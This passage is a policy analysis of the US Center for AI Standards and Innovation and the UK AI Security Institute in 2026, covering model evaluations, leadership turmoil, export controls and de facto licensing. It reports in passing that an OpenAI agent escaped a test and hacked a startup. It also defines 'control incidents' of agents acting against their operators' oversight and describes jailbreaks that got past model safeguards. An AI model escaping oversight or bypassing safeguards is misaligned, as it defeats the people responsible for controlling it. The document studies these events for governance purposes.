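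The center took up both tasks. It published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and one of a newer DeepSeek model in May 2026. Between the two, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones.

These were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the center needed no agreement with the developers to test them. The reports are good evidence of the center's technical skill but weak evidence of its access to companies. American models appeared in the reports mainly for comparison. Someone who knew the center only from its published evaluations might have thought its job was to monitor foreign competitors.

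The center's less visible work was on testing methods. NIST asked for comments by the end of March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to testing language models with automated sets of questions and tasks. Other NIST documents from this period covered the statistics of such tests and ways to monitor AI systems after release. The center also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. An office preparing for later regulation would need much of this work, although nothing suggests that the administration ordered it for that reason.

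### A name from the White House

The center's third name came from a change in official terminology. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump ordered the whole executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST also retitled its general page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017), so the change was not aimed at the center. The center's page still lists every duty that FedScoop and Nextgov reported in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

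The center's first large document under its new name continued a task from the Action Plan. In October it wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's rules, security or oversight. Cases where an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving do not count. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

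The guidance recommends that companies build ways to stop an agent quickly, keep evidence, notify the government and share information publicly. Raunak and Cihon had presented their outline of the problem in May, so the work continued through changes of director and name. Legislators who wanted to make incident reporting compulsory could borrow the definitions, but they would still have to decide how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, because the guidance leaves a common severity scale for later.

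### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the center's director. The White House removed him four days later. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. This motive is plausible, but no official has confirmed it on the record.

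Chris Fall, a science administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to an unnamed Commerce Department official, everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cited press reports that the White House had forced Fall out as well. The public evidence does not show which account is right. The department made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head and expected to name a permanent head within weeks. ABC News found in November that the post was still unfilled.

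Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing under an acting director. Its staff still included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. But Raman, the acting director, also had to run the rest of NIST, so the center had no full-time leader during the months when the White House was working out its policy on testing models.

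### What the center stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the center. Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited the article in a letter and referred to reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the administration to let the research appear "to the extent possible", arguing that published evaluations helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and gave other researchers something to build on.

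Budd addressed the letter to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser and sent the Commerce Secretary only a copy. He apparently thought the White House was deciding what a Commerce Department office could publish.

The center still published some research during the halt, so ABC News' statement that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On 17 July the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its launch. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the UK institute, followed six days later. It covered another Moonshot model, which had been out for only a week.

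In the joint study, testers had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers acknowledged that Moonshot's hosting allowed only some of the usual tests and that the simulated network had no defenders.

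NIST's list of AI announcements shows no newer model evaluation up to early December, though the list is incomplete. The public was therefore learning much less about test results, even as the center kept publishing guidance on how to test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, open for comment until February 2027, about measuring uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.

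The evaluations that did come out also stopped including some results. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) cited reports that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The July assessments are consistent with those reports, since the main findings on GLM-5.2 cover its abilities, safeguards and security but do not mention censorship, and the Kimi K3 study was only about cyberattacks. Khanna asked why the center had dropped a subject that the president's plan had assigned to it, and why the department had removed information about testing agreements from its website. He requested answers by 1 September.

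National security may explain part of the silence. An executive order of 2 June had just set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and a public report on what an American model can attack might help an attacker. But national security does not explain why the center would stop reporting on Chinese censorship. Capture by American companies is also a poor explanation, since those companies had reason to welcome bad publicity for a Chinese rival. The administration has not published its reasons. Whatever they were, the center was publishing on fewer subjects than its mandate covered, which is narrowing in the sense used here.

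### Reporting to the White House

ABC News' account of the new reporting line relies on two unnamed former officials, who said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters had earlier relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there. Both accounts describe closer ties to the White House but differ on the arrangement, and neither outlet cited a public order establishing it. The White House did not answer ABC News' specific questions about the center.

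A director who answers to the president's advisers has less independence and will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses them or a company they favor. An informal arrangement makes this worse, because members of Congress cannot easily find out who told the center to change or withhold something. If there were a formal order, they could at least ask the Commerce Department to produce it.

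But the center already had little independence to lose. By the time of these reports, the White House had dismissed one director and, according to press accounts, stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The center sat several levels down in the Commerce Department at the time, but this formal distance from the president had not protected it.

That distance may have reduced its influence. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and the government also delayed a release by OpenAI. Transformer reports that the center had apparently tested the Anthropic model days earlier, and that Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. But the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, several cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results seem to have had little effect on it. If the center's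 staff had worked in the White House, they might at least have been present for the discussions.

Being present when decisions are made would not guarantee the center's engineers any influence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced a new body in early October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. The engineers would now have to compete for attention with that body as well as with the president's other advisers. That they gained influence is still a prediction. There is more evidence that they lost independence, but most of it predates the new reporting line.

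### Access, authority and independence

The center did best at getting access to models. In the Kimi K3 study, the testers ran American models with some safeguards switched off so that the models would refuse fewer tasks. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the developers must have provided special access in the summer of 2026. Some of that access may have come through the UK institute, which ran the study with the center. In May and June, the center had announced new agreements with three developers, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

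Less is known publicly about what the center did with its access. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents with their new models that describe pre-release testing. Transformer points out that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's two restricted models credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. The center may have found less because it had fewer people. It may also have shared its findings privately with the companies or other parts of the government. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work, so the article's case for a stronger center is not impartial, but anyone can check this comparison in the published documents.

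The center had almost no authority, since neither the developers nor the rest of the government had any legal duty to act on its findings. When the June order assigned new tasks, it gave the classified tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency, which already had more power and money. The center could still contribute, and Budd urged the administration to let it work with the NSA. But the assignment was an early sign that new powers might go to other agencies, as authority over commercial biotechnology did in 1986.

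The center's record is worst on independence. The strongest evidence is public. Three people ran the center within four months, and its evaluations left out a subject in its mandate. The reasons for both are much less certain because the accounts of them come mostly from unnamed people. The letters from Budd and Khanna show that members of both parties took the reports seriously, but they do not independently confirm that someone ordered the halt, because both men relied on the press for that claim.

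### The bill to make the center permanent

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved in June 2026, would give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This has the same initials as the second name. It would still leave out the word "safety", though it includes a related purpose, security.

Most of the bill would put the center's existing work into law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center could then do similar work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Being established in law might also help the center recruit, since engineers may hesitate to join an office that the next secretary could close.

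Obernolte cited uncertainty about the right numbers when he withdrew his amendments on funding and hiring. On funding, two unnamed people gave Transformer another reason: a House rule kept the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. If both explanations are true, the low figure reflects House procedure more than opposition to the center. Roll Call reported that the science committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported raising the figure.

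The bill would require officials to study whether the center should have more authority, and whether it should leave NIST for another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. According to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers had discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War instead, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote business. Such a move could give the center better computers or more experience with secrets. It would also separate the center from NIST, whose reputation rests on careful measurement, and a military department would probably publish even less.

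Writing the center and its duties into law this way would have done little to prevent the events of 2026. The president could still have dismissed Burns, and the White House could still have held back reports unless the law required the center to publish them. Requiring the center to publish its evaluations by a fixed date, except for classified details, would address the problem more directly. But it would also give the administration and the companies more reason to oppose the bill, which might then lose its unanimous support.

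Congress can also influence the center through annual spending bills and the statements that accompany them. Agencies usually follow these statements, although they are not laws. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens by presenting AI research at NIST and other agencies, along with quantum science and weather research, as a way to improve American competitiveness. This is closer to Lutnick's description of the center than to Kelly's.

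The committee's vote in June did not make the center permanent, because the full House and the Senate also have to pass the bill. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

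## Whether US voluntary testing agreements became legal authority

In December 2026 no federal law required a developer to let the US center, or any other agency, test a model before release. Yet in June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another. Most of the power that officials used in June came from outside the testing agreements. Many commentators concluded that the United States now effectively licensed AI models. If they are right, voluntary testing may have become compulsory in practice without a vote in Congress.

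### Three rounds of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made promises to the White House about their AI systems. They would test the systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with governments, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The promises gave the government no right to examine a model. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* describes them as non-binding and limited to models more powerful than the best available at the time.

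President Biden's executive order went further three months later. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defense, to require companies training the largest models to share certain safety test results (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The companies still did not have to hand over the models. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months, until Trump revoked the order.

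In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements promising the US center access to models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the center would receive major new models before and after release, do joint research with the companies, and suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding. The companies decided whether to follow the center's suggestions and when to release their models.

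In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often gave the center model versions with safeguards reduced or removed, staff from other agencies could take part in the testing, and some of it could happen in classified facilities. This was deeper access than NIST had described in 2024. But product improvements were still voluntary, and NIST mentioned no power to delay a release.

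NIST also announced that the center had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements, and it is good evidence that companies kept submitting models after the president and the center's name changed. It is much weaker evidence that the tests changed anything, because the total doesn't show whether any developer fixed a fault or postponed a launch as a result. It also doesn't show how many different models the center examined or how long it had with each, and NIST's wording seems to cover tests after release as well as before.

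### Section 3 of the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told Fox Business that the administration was studying a process in which companies would release such models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". On 2 June Trump signed a much milder executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 covers the testing of new models.

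The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a testing system. They had to consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary acting through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the center.

Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark, or secret set of tests, to measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting a list of officials, none of them from Commerce or NIST. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although the center tests for both dangers.

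Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b) of the order, developers could ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with it to choose those partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that press reports often misdescribed the 30 days as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a covered model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 September, the government could have access from 2 August. The order sets no deadline for releasing the model to the public, and it doesn't define a trusted partner.

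An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Brennan Center also asks what would happen if the testers had not finished after 30 days or disagreed with the developer about a fix. Formally, the developer could still release the model.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for AI models. This does not stop officials from using powers that Congress gave them in other laws, all of which section 5 preserves. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the voluntary framework had become compulsory could not sue the government for violating section 3(c).

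Even so, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order creates the government test a workable mandatory system would need to identify when a model has become dangerous. That is a reasonable version of the platform view, but if Congress later builds on this work, it may use the NSA's tests rather than those of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

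The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more cautious and warns of gaps if major developers stay out, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on money Congress had already appropriated.

### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's two newest models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not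 reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

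The US government and the UK institute had both tried to break Fable's safeguards before its launch. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards in general. Someone could still find a narrower method later, so the dispute was mostly about how dangerous a narrow one was.

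The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a single company, without prior public rulemaking, that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was new.

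Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power over exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the letter poorly, because the letter also cut off people in friendly countries. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

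A more basic problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Export law can apply inside the United States because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as an export to that person's home country. The letter is lawful on this theory only if answering a foreign user's question counts as releasing the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that it does. The user sees an answer but never the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce had earlier taken the position that potential access to a technology alone is not a release. Its rules also leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

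Commerce could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. The House had also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

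On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some American organizations that run critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic then restored access to Fable worldwide, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, the German broadcaster DW reported. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review before the letter and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

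### The first release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request instead of a letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the offices of the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

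OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the government approved each of about 20 companies. According to a later Axios report, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" on 8 July for a broad launch.

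OpenAI had been discussing the model with the government since before the Anthropic letter, and it knew that it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected the government to approve individual customers. The timing therefore only partly supports critics who see the letter as the reason OpenAI complied. The letter may have tightened the restrictions without being the reason for the talks. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's.

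The request to OpenAI also makes it less likely that the administration acted against Anthropic only out of hostility, because OpenAI had no similar feud with the government and still had to hold back its model. The administration had shown plenty of hostility toward Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models, and a federal judge found the label unconstitutional. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also celebrated the export controls.

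### A secret framework and a public accord

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, though the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed and commented on a draft, while smaller developers could not read the rules. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covered and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

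On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of protection in each company:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
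- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord is more detailed than the 2023 promises, particularly about auditing. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. It leaves open the possibility that turning the measures into law will eventually make sense. Three months after his administration had decided who could use a new model, Trump called the accord morally binding and was again saying that AI companies should police themselves.

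### Was it licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the government was in effect licensing models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president had taken control of when companies release powerful models, what standards the models must meet and who gets them first. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches much the same conclusion about the June order in *What Should Be Done* (2026). In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) takes the GPT-5.6 request as evidence that the government was not just singling out Anthropic.

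A license is normally based on a law that forbids an activity without permission, and the applicant can usually challenge a refusal. The American arrangements varied much more.

| Arrangement | Legal power | Who decided | Ways to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | None | The developer | The developer could refuse access |
| Framework under the June order | None cited | The NSA on which models are covered, the developer on release | No right enforceable in court |
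| Controls on Anthropic | Export control law, on a disputed reading | The Commerce Secretary | A lawsuit, on limited grounds |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | None cited | White House offices and OpenAI | No formal order to challenge |
| September accord | None | The companies | None needed, since it creates no legal duty |

Only the controls on Anthropic were legally compulsory. For 18 days the company needed a license for foreign users, though not for the release itself. The controls were hard to challenge in court because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules for suing agencies. A plaintiff mainly has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which probably left the court with little to decide. The department could therefore still use the same legal theory in another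 letter.

OpenAI's case looked more like licensing in practice, because the government apparently approved customers and then a public launch. But a request is hard to challenge. OpenAI would have had to refuse first, two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and then wait for the government to respond.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated two companies' strongest models in June and early July. The framework is secret, so it is harder to say whether the description still fits. A reported September request to keep new models from the UK institute during American reviews suggests that some reviews continued. Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether a developer could now refuse a review and release its model anyway.

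The administration says it has no licensing system, and it can point to section 3(c) for support. Sacks presented the export controls as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules.

Both developers objected more to the method than to government power. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It had also told Politico that it wanted mandatory evaluations for companies developing advanced systems. Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry longed for the kind of regulation Biden had favored.

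Pressure on companies might unexpectedly lead to a law, because companies that fear arbitrary orders have a reason to ask for predictable rules. Followers of George Stigler, who argued that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit, would be more skeptical. Just Security argues that the largest developers gain from an arrangement in which they help choose the trusted partners, and that making it mandatory would lock in their advantage.

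Most critics also accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a model. The Center for American Progress says the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, review by judges and possibly a congressional override. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the existing arrangement the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

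### Statute, pressure or transfer

In 2026, Congress could have made voluntary testing compulsory, officials could have used unrelated powers to make companies cooperate, or the work could have moved to another agency.

Congress did not make testing compulsory. The AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, the same week an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked a technology startup. Kingdon would expect a bill to appear after such an event. But Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, notes that the Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act, so it would not build on the US center's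 legal basis. The bill to make the center permanent would leave testing voluntary.

The evidence of pressure through unrelated powers is much stronger. Export law is meant to control what reaches foreign countries, but Lutnick used it to settle a dispute over a product's safeguards. Officials can use this kind of power quickly and without a vote, but its use depends on who holds office. Lutnick imposed the controls and removed them within three weeks, and his successor could decline to use them at all. Commerce could apply the power more consistently by publishing a rule with technical thresholds for all developers, an option Mayer Brown describes. That would be closer to hardening, although a court might still decide that remote use of a model is not an export.

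The June order also moved the work, at least on paper, by giving the NSA the decision on covered models. The transfer is partial, because the center kept its own agreements and still tests for biological and chemical risks. How well the agencies taking on the work can do it is also uncertain. The Brennan Center reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI.

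### How much the center's work mattered

The center had already shown that companies would give the government unreleased models and let it test them with safeguards removed. Under the June order, the government asks for the same kind of access, so the order's drafters may have learned from the center's agreements. But no public record shows that the center's staff helped write the order. Early access is also a fairly obvious request, and the 2023 promises had already included testing before release.

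The center's tests had little effect on the decision about Anthropic's models, and the reasons are fairly clear. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that the warning came from another company and went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The export control bureau held the legal power, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter on the same day even if the center had never existed.

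The center may have mattered more once the models were offline. Fall, its director at the time, held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at a summit in France. Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to approve GPT-5.6, and that may have included the center. If so, a test that OpenAI could lawfully have refused became, for a few weeks, a condition of launching its product. The center would then have had influence over a release, but only while Lutnick wanted its opinion.

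## The record of the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute has had a steadier three years than the US center. It has changed its name once and built a staff of more than 100 technical specialists. But like the US center, it tests models only if their developers agree, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly interrupted that arrangement. A few weeks later, British ministers proposed legal powers over AI developers.

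### From taskforce to security institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on large AI models, inspired by the one that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister and spent the first months hiring researchers from universities and AI companies. The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, at the Bletchley Park AI summit, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Tech Monitor reported that a committee of MPs later praised how quickly this had happened.

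When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, they kept most of the research program.

| Research area | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Kept, with more emphasis |
| Strength of models' safeguards | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Kept |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Added, in a team shared with the Home Office |
| Effects on society | Partly kept, including research on persuasion |
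| Bias and freedom of speech | Excluded |

The institute continued to study accidents after "Security" replaced "Safety" in its name, although "security" usually suggests protection from deliberate attacks. The government's earlier definition of AI safety, quoted in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), covered both accidental and deliberate harm. In October 2026 ministers were relying on the institute to help plan for AI agents that act beyond their instructions.

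Excluding bias narrowed the institute's scope, but only slightly, because bias had never been among its main priorities. Other public bodies have only partly filled the gap. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described AI profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. The committee found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but no single body coordinates their work.

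### What the institute has produced

The institute published its first test results in May 2024. They covered five unnamed language models, all of which gave harmful answers after fairly simple attempts to get around their safeguards. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. But jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. For biological misuse, finding one took minutes on one model and several hours on another released six months later.

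The second finding is useful to anyone writing rules on safeguards. Requiring unbreakable safeguards would have banned every model the institute had tested, but a law could reasonably set a minimum time that safeguards must hold up against a skilled attacker. Officials could hardly have known this in 2023.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, citing its parent department's annual report. The department has an interest in making the institute look good, and the total doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic provided better evidence when they credited the institute with specific findings in the release documents for their 2026 models.

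In October, ministers quoted a much larger figure for a different team, the Government Cyber Unit, which had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 participating departments. That work made government systems safer but had little to do with testing frontier models.

The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, released in 2024. A tester supplies tasks, chooses how the model will attempt them and which tools it may use, and sets a scoring method. Because the format is shared, a tester in another country can run the same test on a different model or check the original result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. They think it could become the industry standard if the government keeps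 supporting it.

Evaluators who have built hundreds of tests in Inspect would find it hard to switch, and Paul Pierson's work on policy feedback suggests that such commitments make a policy harder to reverse. Inspect would still be useful if developers stopped sending the institute their unreleased models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. This is good evidence that other governments found the idea attractive, but weaker evidence that such bodies lead to regulation, because those governments mostly adopted the idea of a testing body without enforcement powers.

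The institute has been less responsive to Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee needed to meet the institute to finish an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In a letter asking for an urgent meeting, it complained that its request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The proposed date then fell in a parliamentary recess.

### Access before September 2026

At the Bletchley summit, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding. Months later, in May 2024, the Commons science committee raised concern at suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access, according to Wired-Gov. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

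Ministers could have punished companies by naming them publicly, without needing a new law. This might have worked on a company that cared about its reputation in Britain, but it could also have made the next company less willing to negotiate.

Access seems to have improved after that. In a May 2026 Commons exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister called the institute one of the only labs in the world that had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example. However, "engaged" could mean several weeks with an unreleased model or a few meetings about one.

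### Seventeen days

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. The usual figure for the length of the interruption may reflect the 17 days between these reports rather than how long the institute went without models.

The AI minister gave the British government's account the next day in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan described several weeks of work with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before their release. The talks included a meeting of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and discussions at the United Nations in New York. Narayan confirmed that the institute was now evaluating the latest models, including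 Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Narayan did not mention the White House's request, and the word "retain" suggests that Britain had never lost access. The minister had an obvious diplomatic reason to put it this way. Narayan also did not say what Britain had offered in return, whether American agencies would still go first, or what would happen if Washington made the same request again. The statement is therefore evidence that the institute was testing new models by 12 October, but not that its access was now secure.

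In 2024, companies had apparently been reluctant to share their models. The 2026 interruption happened because a foreign government asked them not to. The institute's good relations with the developers were little help with that, so ministers had to negotiate with the White House.

The institute's reputation may have helped. Developers had credited its findings, and the US center had just worked with it on the Kimi K3 study, so some American officials knew what they would lose. Daniel Carpenter's theory of agency reputation predicts support from such people. But nobody has published an account of why the White House changed its mind, and trade or intelligence interests could have mattered more.

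### The response to escaped agents

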